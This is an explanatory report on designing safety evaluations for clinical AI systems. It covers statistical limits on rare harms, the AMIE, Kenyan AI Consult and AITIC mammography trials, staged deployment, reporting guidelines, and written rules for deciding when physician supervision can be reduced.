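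Some harmful events are often expected whoever provides the care. For example, some people who take blood-pressure tablets will have falls and strokes whether a clinician or an AI renews the prescription. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. That was enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the researchers expected a few liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

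Comparisons need many more patients. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a service had doubled a background harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

### AMIE's zero safety stops

None of AMIE's 100 completed chats had a safety stop, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. That limit rises to about 5% if we allow for differences between the seven supervisors, using the hypothetical correlation from earlier.

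Both figures are limits on stops, which are not the same as harms. The possible harm from mentioning lymphoma was reported in the doctors' survey on 60 visits, but in 16 of those the doctor hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. One "somewhat harmful" rating among the other 44 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%.

Some errors also could not be seen during the chat. In 10 of the 98 cases, AMIE's list omitted the final diagnosis, which a panel established from the patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment. Most of these omissions may have done no harm, because each patient saw a doctor within days. A review at eight weeks is also a good time to count harms. Brodeur and colleagues used the charts this way for the two patients who missed their appointments and found that neither was harmed as a result.

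### When the model changes during a study

After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because a shortage of computing power on the research system had made AMIE slow. They expected performance to fall only minimally.

The 3% limit comes from treating the two versions as one system. For either version alone, 50 chats without a stop are consistent with a stop rate of up to 5.8%. The absence of stops in both versions also doesn't show that the models were equally safe. If Flash had a true stop rate of 3%, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing no stops in 50 chats.

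Results for a replaced model are still some evidence about its successor, because the instructions, patients and supervisors may all stay the same. Researchers can count the old cases at a discount. If the first 50 of 100 chats each count as half a chat, the total is 75 and the limit is 3.9%. The size of the discount is a judgment, so researchers should choose it before they see the new results. A new screen layout might justify almost no discount, but a new model might justify a large one, because even a better model can make mistakes that its predecessor didn't.

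Researchers can also run both versions on the same stored cases and examine the cases where the results differ. This works better for renewals than for chats, because stored cases don't include answers to new questions.

Frequent updates can make it impossible to rule out rare harms for any single version. A clinic that handles 30 cases a day would see 2,700 in three months. If the developer replaced the model every quarter, no version would reach 3,000 cases.

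### Safe with supervision, or safe without it?

As in Utah's pilot, a good safety record under supervision doesn't show that patients would be safe with less supervision, because the results don't distinguish patients the supervisor rescued from those who never needed rescuing.

Suppose two services each handle 3,000 renewals and nobody is harmed. Physicians blocked 3 renewals that would have injured a patient in the first service, and 60 in the second. Both services can claim a harm rate below about 1 in 1,000 with supervision. Without supervision, the rates would have been 1 in 1,000 in the first and 20 in 1,000 in the second.

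To judge whether supervision can be reduced, researchers therefore need to count averted harms as well as actual ones. A cautious estimate treats every error the supervisor stopped as a harm. Because of chance, 3 averted harms in 3,000 renewals are still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6 in 1,000.

The total is still only an estimate, because supervision affects what happens later in a case. If a supervisor corrects a chatbot early, the correction may prevent several later mistakes that nobody will count. Supervisors can also make a case worse. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better, so less supervision might sometimes be safer.

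### Choosing a comparison

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single arm | The service with a fixed limit or past results | Can't show how the same patients would have done with usual care |
| Paired reading | Two decisions about the same case | Each patient receives only one course of care |
| Randomised patients | Similar patients with and without the system | Clinicians may carry habits from one group to the other |
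| Randomised clinics | Whole ways of working | Few independent units |
| Randomised supervision | The same system under closer and lighter supervision | Some patients get less checking |

The AMIE study had no comparison group, which is reasonable for a first test. Adding one helps only if the groups are alike. In a German breast-screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a woman's mammogram was placed in the AI group or the comparison group according to whether radiologists had used the AI to read it. If they tended to use the AI for easier images, the groups would have differed before the AI had any effect.

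Randomising patients avoids this problem, but a clinician who sees the AI's comments in the morning may remember them when treating patients without it in the afternoon. Randomising whole clinics prevents most of this mixing but requires many more patients. For example, if 9,700 patients attend 16 clinics and the intraclass correlation is 0.01, they provide as much information as about 1,400 independent patients, according to the design-effect formula. Randomising about 100 clinicians instead would raise that to about 5,000.

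Randomly assigning different levels of supervision is the most direct test of whether supervision can be reduced. For renewals, physicians might review half of the cases before release and audit the other half the next day. Blinded adjudicators would then count the remaining errors in both halves. Randomizing whole shifts would be better than randomizing single cases, because a physician who has just found an error may check the next case more carefully.

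This design exposes some patients to errors that a physician would have stopped, so it should come after a paired study, in which the software and a physician each decide on every renewal and the patient gets the more cautious decision. The paired study protects patients while showing how often the software alone would have been wrong, but it can't show how physicians or patients behave once the extra check is removed.

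### Non-inferiority margins

A trial of lighter supervision usually aims to show that outcomes are not much worse than under standard supervision. The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest worsening the researchers will accept, and they must choose it before seeing the results. The trial succeeds only if the entire confidence interval lies within the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 extra residual error per 1,000 renewals. The trial finds 0.4 extra errors per 1,000 with lighter supervision (confidence interval 0.3 fewer to 1.1 more). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the trial has failed to show that the increase is within the margin, because the true increase could exceed 1 per 1,000.

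Small margins require large trials. If 2 errors per 1,000 reach patients under close supervision, a trial with this margin needs about 31,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of success when the two kinds of supervision are equally good. Doubling the margin would cut that number to about 8,000, which can tempt investigators to choose a generous margin.

The right non-inferiority margin depends on the severity of the outcome, since one extra late refill per 1,000 is far less serious than one extra death. It should also be smaller than the benefit of the supervision the clinic wants to remove. If physician review prevents only 2 errors per 1,000, a margin of 2 would allow the trial to succeed even if that benefit disappeared.

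### The Kenyan trial of AI advice

A trial in Kenya, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, shows how large a study of patient outcomes has to be. More than 9,600 patients took part at 16 primary care clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial tested AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician decides how to respond.

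The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients or clinics. ReachMD reports that 52 clinical officers, who see patients on their own, had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) describes a plan to contact patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to ask whether their symptoms had improved and whether they had needed more care.

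Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The university says there was no evidence of harm, but the result doesn't rule harm out. If the groups were about the same size, the confidence interval runs from a failure rate roughly 0.4 percentage points lower with AI to one 0.8 points higher, so the tool could have cut treatment failures by a fifth or raised them by two-fifths. Allowing for the clustering of patients by clinician would probably widen the interval.

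Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not significant, whereas the raw percentages show an increase. The 23% figure most likely comes from an analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups, though the article doesn't state this. Adjustments can have a large effect because there were only about 200 failures in the whole trial.

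Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial. He told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, 14 times as many as took part. A standard sample-size calculation gives a similar number for detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

Patients did no better, but a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians who used the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The panel did not know which clinicians had used it. One reason for the difference may be that many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves. The Nigerian study suggests that another may be that reviewers are rewarding better notes.

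The outcome may also have missed some of the benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a baby who seemed to have a cold until a heart check prompted by the tool led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Without the tool, Njeri said, the baby would have gone home. His cold would probably have cleared within 14 days, so the visit might have counted as a success even if the defect had been missed.

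The trial provides little evidence about autonomous action. epocrates reports that experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate. So they may have judged almost 100 unsafe or inappropriate. That rate is tolerable for advice that a clinician can ignore, but it would be alarming in a system that acted on every alert. The review also leaves out visits where the tool should have raised an alert but didn't.

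The tool used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results came out. A trial of 139,000 people would probably take even longer, so its results might apply to a model no longer in use.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing autonomy. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial assessed 31,301 women's screening images in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. It labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

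The trial used a paired design. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, specifies double reading of all cases with and without the software, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
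| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut radiologists' readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers. It also recalled about 220 more women, of whom about 190 did not have cancer. The non-inferiority margin was a relative difference of 5%, and the recall rate rose by 14.8%, so the strategy failed on recall. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, which is hard to reconcile with that margin.)

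For detection, the margin allowed a loss of about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women. If the strategies were equally good, a trial with separate groups would need close to a million women in each to show that any loss was within that margin. A paired trial needs fewer because only the cancers on which the strategies disagree affect the comparison, and there were just 78 of these. It would still have needed about 200,000 women if the strategies were equally good. Far fewer were enough in AITIC because the AI strategy found clearly more cancers.

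Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be detected. The AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. OncoDaily suggests that the AI may be finding disease earlier, but some in situ cancers would never have caused illness, so treating them is unnecessary.

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. Radiologists had read 13 of these with AI support and not acted on them. The software had labelled the other 11 as normal, so under the AI strategy no radiologist would have seen them. These 11 were among 19,917 unread examinations, a rate of about 1 in 1,800, though the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,100. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional image of the breast. Under the AI strategy, overall detection improved with ordinary mammograms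 but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

The headline result combines the effects of two changes that a hospital could make separately, which are adding AI support and leaving some examinations unread. Radiologists found all 228 cancers in the third of examinations that they read with AI support, and leaving the rest unread could only cause cancers to be missed. If a hospital kept the AI support but had two radiologists read every examination, it would, on these figures, find about 11 more cancers with nearly 40,000 more readings, or about 3,600 readings per additional cancer. This is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to leave examinations unread, and the decision depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

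Nobody knows how many cancers both strategies missed. Some would appear later as *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A paired trial can't compare strategies on this outcome, because women were recalled if standard reading found a cancer that the AI had labelled normal. Those cancers were caught before they could become interval cancers.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomised more than 100,000 women to screening with AI or standard double reading. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. Even in a trial this large, at about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have only about 100, so a 12% difference could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers,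 reduces workload* reports that the researchers are checking whether the interval cancers were visible on the original images, which would help to separate reading errors from cancers that grew later. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test leaving any unread.

The Córdoba researchers could count the 11 cancers only because radiologists also read the examinations that the AI had labelled normal. A hospital that stopped reading them would lose this count. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI before hospitals adopt the strategy. In a group of this size, radiologists who read a random tenth of the examinations labelled normal would find only about one of the 11 cancers. The hospital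 would also need to link its screening records to a cancer registry and wait for the interval cancers to appear.

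## Testing in stages under ordinary working conditions

A trial large enough to show that harm is rare exposes thousands of patients to a system that few clinicians have used. Testing in stages limits this risk, because the system gets more patients and more freedom only as the evidence grows. A sensible sequence has four stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What the protocol must fix beforehand |
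|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Errors on current cases, missing data, slow responses | How patients and supervisors will behave | Software version, how to judge a right answer, length |
| Small supervised pilot with a planned pause | Common problems with set-up, training and supervision | Uncommon harms | Number of patients, who reviews the data, what would stop the study |
| Full supervision of every action | Interruption rate, workload, share of errors caught | How patients would do with less supervision | Definitions, staffing, audit sample, stopping rules |
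| Wider use | Rare harms, differences between clinics, decline over time | How the same patients would have done without the system | Measures to monitor, review dates, what would bring back closer supervision |

### Silent running

Silent running is a harder test than stored cases because the software gets each patient's record as it stands at that moment. If the software handles a renewal on Tuesday and a kidney result arrives on Thursday, it can't use that result, even though the stored record will include it.

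*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends freezing the model before this stage, then measuring missing data, response times, results for subgroups and how often patients fall outside the group the model supports. For a conditionally autonomous system, this last figure helps predict the number of handovers before anyone has to respond to them.

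The length of a silent trial depends on how common the important outcomes are and how long they take to appear, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. If 1 in 100 renewal requests has a hidden reason not to renew, and a clinic receives 30 requests a day, collecting 50 such cases would take 5,000 requests, or about five and a half months.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a system that searches clinical notes for six side effects of a type of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or liver. The system doesn't treat patients. On 263 stored notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real side effects that the system found with the share of its detections that were right. The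 researchers then ran the system silently on 884 new notes between May and July 2025, and the score fell to 0.72.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the second also measures how accurately the system extracted two other labels, the clinician's view of the cause and how certain the clinician was. But these labels scored 0.92 and 0.93 on the stored notes, so including them probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in how clinicians write notes and in the mix of cases.

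A different mix of notes can lower a system's F1 score even if the system reads each kind of note just as well. Suppose a system finds 90% of side effects and raises a false alarm on 5% of the notes without one. If 500 of 1,000 notes describe a side effect, it makes 450 correct detections and 25 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.92. If only 100 notes do, it makes 90 correct detections and 45 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.77. Developers who test on a collection with many side effects will therefore get a higher score than they would on notes where side effects are rarer.

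The silent trial could not show whether the system helped anybody. To test this, the researchers ran a separate randomised study, in which 17 research staff labelled notes about 2.7 minutes faster with the system than without it. *High Time for Pathology AI* states that, in general, silent running cannot directly establish a reduction in workload or a change in clinical decisions. Silent running also cannot measure complacency. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers hid the AI's output from radiologists, which removed the risk of automation bias but also made it impossible to study.

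If a system whose output is hidden from clinicians flags a dangerous prescription that a physician has just approved, someone on the research team may see the flag in time to help. The protocol should specify who reviews the output, how soon, and when they must alert the clinician. Cases in which they do so should be counted separately, because the system's output has affected care.

Researchers have few shared standards for this stage. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that a review led by the university found wide variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a major gap in evidence of how AI performs locally. A hospital may therefore need its own silent trial even if another hospital has completed one.

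A chatbot can't be tested entirely silently, because its next question depends on the patient's last answer. Developers usually use actors or simulated patients instead. Part of a chatbot's work can still be tested silently. For example, AMIE drafted management plans that nobody used, and physicians later rated the doctors' own plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The study therefore found a weakness in AMIE without any patient receiving a worse plan.

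### The pilot and the planned pause

The first group of supervised patients should be small, and the study should then pause even if nothing has gone wrong. The AMIE study began with ten patients, who saw five attending physicians. Brodeur and colleagues then paused recruitment, as planned, while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the safety supervision was effective. The protocol did not change afterwards.

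A planned pause has an advantage over an investigation after an incident because reviewers also read the chats in which nothing seemed to go wrong, where a supervisor may have missed something.

Ten patients are enough to expose common problems. A fault that affects one patient in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in 100 has only a 10% chance. Even if all ten chats pass without a safety stop, the true stop rate could be as high as 26%.

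Brodeur and colleagues do not say what finding would have prevented the study from resuming after its pause. A protocol should specify this, because a team that has spent months preparing will be inclined to see any problem as fixable. At least one reviewer should come from outside the team. A major software change, such as AMIE's switch to a faster model halfway through the study, should also trigger another pause. The researchers do not report a second one.

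### From full supervision to wider use

In the third stage, a clinician watches or reviews every action, as in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot. The number of patients grows, and the service moves to its normal hours and staffing. Most measurements of interruptions, workload and detection belong in this stage. The protocol also needs rules for suspending the system at short notice. For example, a clinic might suspend it after any serious harm, or after two residual errors of the same kind in a week.

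Wider use brings in new clinics and many more patients, so it can reveal problems that were too rare or too local to appear before. It also lasts long enough for the patients, the drugs and the record system to change. Planning for this stage is often limited. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which 84% of frameworks for introducing AI covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. The review also found that practical standards for how often to check a system, and what result should prompt action, remain incomplete.

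A clinic could set its own rule, such as auditing 100 uninterrupted renewals a month and returning to full supervision if three or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, it would find three or more errors by chance in about 8% of months. The clinic should decide beforehand whether it can accept that many false alarms, because otherwise staff will start explaining them away.

### What real conditions require

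Clinicians work under time pressure, with incomplete information and frequent interruptions, and *TRIAGE* warns that tests without these conditions can substantially overestimate a system's reliability. Several ordinary features of a clinic are easy for a study to leave out:

- **Unselected patients.** The study should offer the system to everyone the service will eventually accept, including people who are hard to recruit.
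- **Nights and busy periods.** A study that runs from nine to five on weekdays covers less than a quarter of the week.
- **Supervisors with other duties.** If supervisors will eventually answer handovers between appointments, they should do so in the third stage too.
- **Incomplete records.** Leaving out patients with missing results removes the cases in which the software is most likely to go wrong.
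- **Poor connections.** Patients lose their signal, and pharmacy databases go down.

Patients also misunderstand questions. Someone whose doctor has always spoken of "a bit of protein in the urine" may honestly answer no when software asks about kidney disease. Others push back, for instance by insisting that their doctor always renews a drug the software has declined to renew. A study should record whether the software changed its answer and whether the patient had given a good reason for the change.

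The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 online participants tried to identify health conditions. The centre says that existing evaluations of language models do not reflect the complexity of interacting with real users. Research staff should therefore avoid coaching patients on how to phrase their answers, unless the later service will coach them too.

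### How a study can be safer than later use

Research staff make a study run smoothly, and some of what they do protects patients. The AMIE study had several such protections that an ordinary service might lack:

| | In the AMIE study | In a possible ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients | A research coordinator screened patients daily | The booking system offers the chat |
| Getting started | Supervisors helped some patients with log-ins, microphones and screen sharing | The patient manages alone, perhaps on a phone |
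| Supervision | One physician watched each chat from start to finish | One clinician covers several chats between other tasks |
| After the chat | The supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected errors | The chat window closes |
| Transcript | Research staff emailed it to the doctor | The software files it in the record |

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 114 patients started a chat, equal to about 8% of the number of visits. People over 60 made more than half of the visits, but only 39% of the participants analysed said they were 50 or older. Supervisors noted that older patients often needed longer chats, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. A service with the clinic's usual mix of patients would therefore probably need more supervision per chat than the study did.

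Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate the technical barriers, because they recruited only people with a suitable computer.

None of this help was improper, and a first study should have plenty of it. But researchers should log it as they would an interruption. If a coordinator notices that a patient's real complaint is chest pain and sends them to hospital, the later service will need another way to catch such cases. Research staff can then withdraw before the third stage ends to test whether interruptions or errors increase.

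### Leaving the operating domain, and failing safely

Daily screening keeps many unsuitable patients away from the software, so a study may record few exits from the operating domain. Researchers should count the patients whom staff screened out, with the reasons, and those who later left the domain. For each exit, they should record who noticed it and how the patient got care.

Researchers need an audit to find the exits from the operating domain that nobody noticed. Suppose an audit of 1,000 renewal requests finds 40 outside the domain. The software handed over 30 of them, a physician stopped 6, and 4 went through. The software therefore recognised 75% of the exits, and the software and physician together caught 90%. The log alone would show only 36 exits, and researchers relying on it would calculate these figures as 83% and 100%.

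The protocol should also state what the system must do when part of it fails. If renewal software loses its connection to the pharmacy database, it should hand over the request and tell the patient what to do if they are about to run out of tablets. A connection failure just after the software sends a prescription is more troublesome, because if the software gets no confirmation and resends the order, the patient may receive twice the supply.

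Researchers can cause such failures deliberately in a test environment with fictional patients. They should record whether the software stopped, how long it took a person to find out, and whether the software repeated or lost any action when it restarted. When a failure happens by itself in the live study, they should record the same things and keep the patient in the results. Five patients in AMIE's study were cut off by a failure. In a service that replaced an appointment, what happened to such patients would be a safety outcome.

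### Separate results for different groups

An overall average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Separate results are most useful for groups in which there is a specific reason to expect more errors or more harm:

- older patients and those who take many medicines
- people with kidney disease, pregnancy or another condition that changes whether a drug is safe
- people who use a second language, have trouble reading or rarely use computers
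- ethnic groups for whom the software or the records may be less accurate
- patients treated at night or at a clinic that joined late

Researchers should choose the main groups beforehand. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, one would be expected to look different by chance.

Small groups of patients need longer under full supervision because their results are less certain. Suppose 1,000 patients renew prescriptions without harm, and 40 of them are over 85. The upper 95% limit on the harm rate is 0.3% for all 1,000 patients but about 7% for the 40. To lower the limit to 0.3% for patients over 85, the clinic would need 1,000 of them without harm, or about 25,000 patients in all at the same proportion. In the AMIE study, about five of the 98 patients analysed were Asian. With no safety stops in five patients, the upper 95% limit on the stop rate is 45%.

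Results from other patient groups can supply some of the missing evidence if the likely errors are the same. Lost connections are probably no more common among 85-year-olds than among younger patients, but harmful doses are more common. The clinic can therefore keep full supervision for the oldest patients after relaxing it for others. The extra checking slows their care a little, so the clinic should report their waiting times separately too.

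### What the reporting guidelines ask for

The DECIDE-AI guideline sets out what researchers should report about early studies in live clinical care. SPIRIT-AI does the same for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI for reports of randomised trials.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it report the rate and causes of significant errors, any harm or risk to patients, changes to the software during the study, and results for subgroups chosen beforehand. They also report how easy the system was to use, how users' performance changed with experience, and when and why users departed from its recommendations.

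SPIRIT-AI, which Cruz Rivera and colleagues present in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, applies before a trial starts. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it requires researchers to describe the planned system, the workflow and how inputs and outputs will be handled. CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. These include the software version, how the trial handled poor or missing data, what skills users needed, and an analysis of errors or a reason for not doing one. Liu and colleagues also encourage researchers to compare error rates between subgroups, but this is not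 one of the 14 items.

None of the three has an item for interruptions or supervisory workload. The closest is DECIDE-AI's item on disagreement between users and the system, which would cover many supervisor stops. Its item on changes to clinical workflow could include workload. But a study could satisfy both items without reporting the number of handovers or the minutes spent supervising. This is partly because Vasey and colleagues wrote DECIDE-AI for systems that support a clinician's decision rather than act autonomously. CONSORT-AI does allow for systems that act, since its examples of output include a closed-loop device adjusting a drug infusion.

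Studies can still report what these guidelines leave out, because all three are minimum standards. A study of conditional autonomy could add a table of interruptions by type, with denominators, and another of supervisors' time. Vasey and colleagues warn that following DECIDE-AI does not show that a study was well designed.

Newer guidelines have not closed the gap. The 2025 updates to the general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists put more emphasis on harms. The recent STARD-AI guideline, described in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026), covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Mese and colleagues (2026) introduced REFINE, a checklist for medical research on language models and other large general-purpose models, with items including prompts and random variation in answers. The EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines lists DECIDE-AI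 in its original form.

### The dispute over "phase 1"

Vasey and colleagues compare early studies of clinical AI to phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials. In a phase 1 trial, researchers usually give a new drug to a few people to find a safe dose. In the common "3+3" design, three patients take a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three take a higher dose, and if one does, the next three take the same dose. The researchers stop raising the dose once two patients at the same dose have had a serious side effect.

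Prasad, an oncologist, objects that a recent *Lancet* trial of AI was labelled phase 1 although it involved no dose-finding. Prasad does not name the trial, but the description fits AMIE's, since a third party could stop a patient from using the AI and never did. Prasad's other complaint, that the trial did not use Simon's two-stage design, is weaker because that design is meant for phase 2 drug trials, to end them early if too few patients respond.

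Prasad has a good case about the name. The closest equivalent to a dose would be how much freedom the system has, and AMIE's did not increase from one group of patients to the next. The preprint's title uses "feasibility study", which is more accurate and less likely to suggest that the researchers established a safe level of use.

Prasad's broader objection is that such studies have little value, whatever they are called. Patients already ask AI about their health, so Prasad considers a small safety trial as unnecessary as a trial of eating oranges. But widespread use does not show that something is safe. A doctor who worked on the Oxford trial warned that language models can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. Patients may also trust a chatbot more when their own clinic offers it. Nor is asking a chatbot about a drug at home comparable to using a system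 that can act, for example by sending a prescription to the pharmacy.

Prasad instead wants a randomised trial that measures something important to patients, such as time in hospital or deaths within 30 days. An uncontrolled study like AMIE's cannot show that patients do better. Prasad had yet to see such a randomised trial, although the Kenyan trial of AI Consult comes close. HealthDay (2026) reports a study which found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

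The best reason to do an early study first is that it makes the later trial more likely to give a clear answer. In the AMIE study, doctors had the chance to read the chatbot's output before only 73% of the visits for which they completed a survey. If the benefit comes from reading it, a randomised trial with the same problem would measure only 73% of that benefit and need almost twice as many patients to detect it. Fixing the delivery of transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting the extra patients. Vasey and colleagues say that early studies are usually too small for a useful comparison of outcomes, and they treat a comparison group as optional.

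The two kinds of study are compatible. According to epocrates, the researchers who counted the 1,357 devices propose gathering evidence in stages modelled on drug development, starting with tests on past data, followed by prospective studies in working clinics and then trials of patient outcomes at several centres.

Fosset and colleagues are more doubtful about the last step, arguing that conventional randomised trials suit clinical AI poorly because they are slow and rigid while the software keeps changing. Prasad similarly complains that the chatbots compared in papers have all changed by the time the papers come out. This complaint applies even more to the trials Prasad recommends, since they take longer. Testing updates as they arrive would reduce the problem, but only if researchers specify in the trial protocol, in advance, which changes are small enough to accept and which require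 going back to silent running.

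## Deciding when supervision can be reduced

Once physicians have checked every AI action for months and the results look good, somebody will propose that they check fewer. The clinic should write down beforehand which results would justify this, because a manager who has already promised the savings will accept almost any result.

### A written rule

Suppose an invented group of clinics uses software that recommends 4,000 renewals a month. Physicians review all of them before release. The clinics would like physicians to review a random one in five and let the rest go straight to the pharmacy. They agree to do this only if the results from three months meet four conditions:

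| Condition | How the clinics measure it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error | Independent clinicians audit 3,000 random recommendations against full health records | Upper 95% limit below 5 errors per 1,000 |
| Detection | A test team plants 100 errors in the review queue | Lower 95% limit above 80% caught |
| Peak load | Supervisors' load in the busiest hour, at the staffing planned after the change | Below 75% |
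| Interruptions | Supervisor stops and handovers, counted separately | No rise that the clinics can't explain |

The audit has to include recommendations that physicians blocked. Under lighter review, physicians would check only a fifth of recommendations, so four-fifths of the ones they blocked would have gone through. An audit of released renewals alone would therefore make the change look safer than it is. Counting every wrong recommendation slightly overstates the risk, because physicians will still stop some errors in the fifth they check.

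With 3,000 audited cases, the software passes if the auditors find eight errors or fewer. Software with a true error rate of 5 per 1,000 would pass only about 4% of the time. Software within the limit can also fail. It would pass 85% of the time at a true rate of 2 per 1,000, but only 46% of the time at 3 per 1,000. Fewer good systems would fail a larger audit. Clinics that renewed anti-clotting drugs would want a stricter limit.

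Physicians must catch at least 87 of the 100 planted errors to meet the detection condition. Both limits assume that cases are independent, so the clinics should allow for clustering if a few physicians do most of the reviewing. At the load ceiling, the simple queue model gives an average wait of 12 minutes for a four-minute task, which is acceptable for renewals.

The clinics can explain a rise in interruptions if they can trace it to a known cause in the log. For example, Utah's proposed extra questions about anti-clotting drugs would add handovers of a predictable kind. A rise with no known cause suggests that the software, the patients or the records have changed.

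### A quarter that passes on interruptions and fails on detection

Here are two invented quarters:

| | January–March | April–June | Does April–June pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stops in 12,000 recommendations | 360 (3%) | 240 (2%) | Yes |
| Handovers in 16,000 requests | 4,000 (25%) | 4,000 (25%) | Yes |
| Errors in 3,000 audited recommendations | 7 (upper limit 4.4 per 1,000) | 6 (upper limit 3.9 per 1,000) | Yes |
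| Planted errors caught | 92 of 100 (lower limit 86%) | 61 of 100 (lower limit 52%) | No |
| Peak load | 70% | 68% | Yes |

Interruptions fell by a third in the second quarter, but auditors found about as many errors as before, so the software had hardly improved, if at all. Physicians were probably checking less carefully, since they caught a smaller share of the planted errors. If they caught real errors as often as planted ones, about 2 wrong renewals reached patients in the first quarter and about 9 in the second.

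The clinics should find out why detection fell, try a remedy such as shorter shifts, and run another quarter of review. A manager could instead conclude from the same table that the review isn't worth paying for, because the software passes the audit on its own and physicians miss four errors in ten. This argument has some merit, since at a minute per case the second quarter's review took 200 hours and stopped about 15 errors. But the audit covers only last quarter's software, patients and drugs. If any of these changes, the clinics will depend on the remaining reviews to reveal new errors, and the same physicians will be doing them.

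### Why no interruption threshold works

A simpler rule would reduce review once physicians stopped no more than 2% of recommendations. These clinics would have met it in June because their physicians had become complacent. Elsewhere, cautious physicians who like to see a recent potassium result might stop 6% of recommendations from equally accurate software. Their caution would keep them above the limit, so they would have to continue reviewing every recommendation.

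A target also gives physicians a reason to stop the software less often. If they know that full review ends once the stop rate falls to 2%, each stop delays the day they get their time back. Going from 3% to 2% means letting through 120 doubtful cases in three months, or about two per working day across all the clinics. This can happen without dishonesty if tired physicians let the software continue when they are unsure.

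Interruptions are more useful as a reason to investigate, and a sudden fall in them deserves as much attention as a rise. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Dinc and Ardic recommend monitoring override frequency and abnormal patterns of action, among other things, and tying the findings to update policies set in advance.

### Looking at the data more than once

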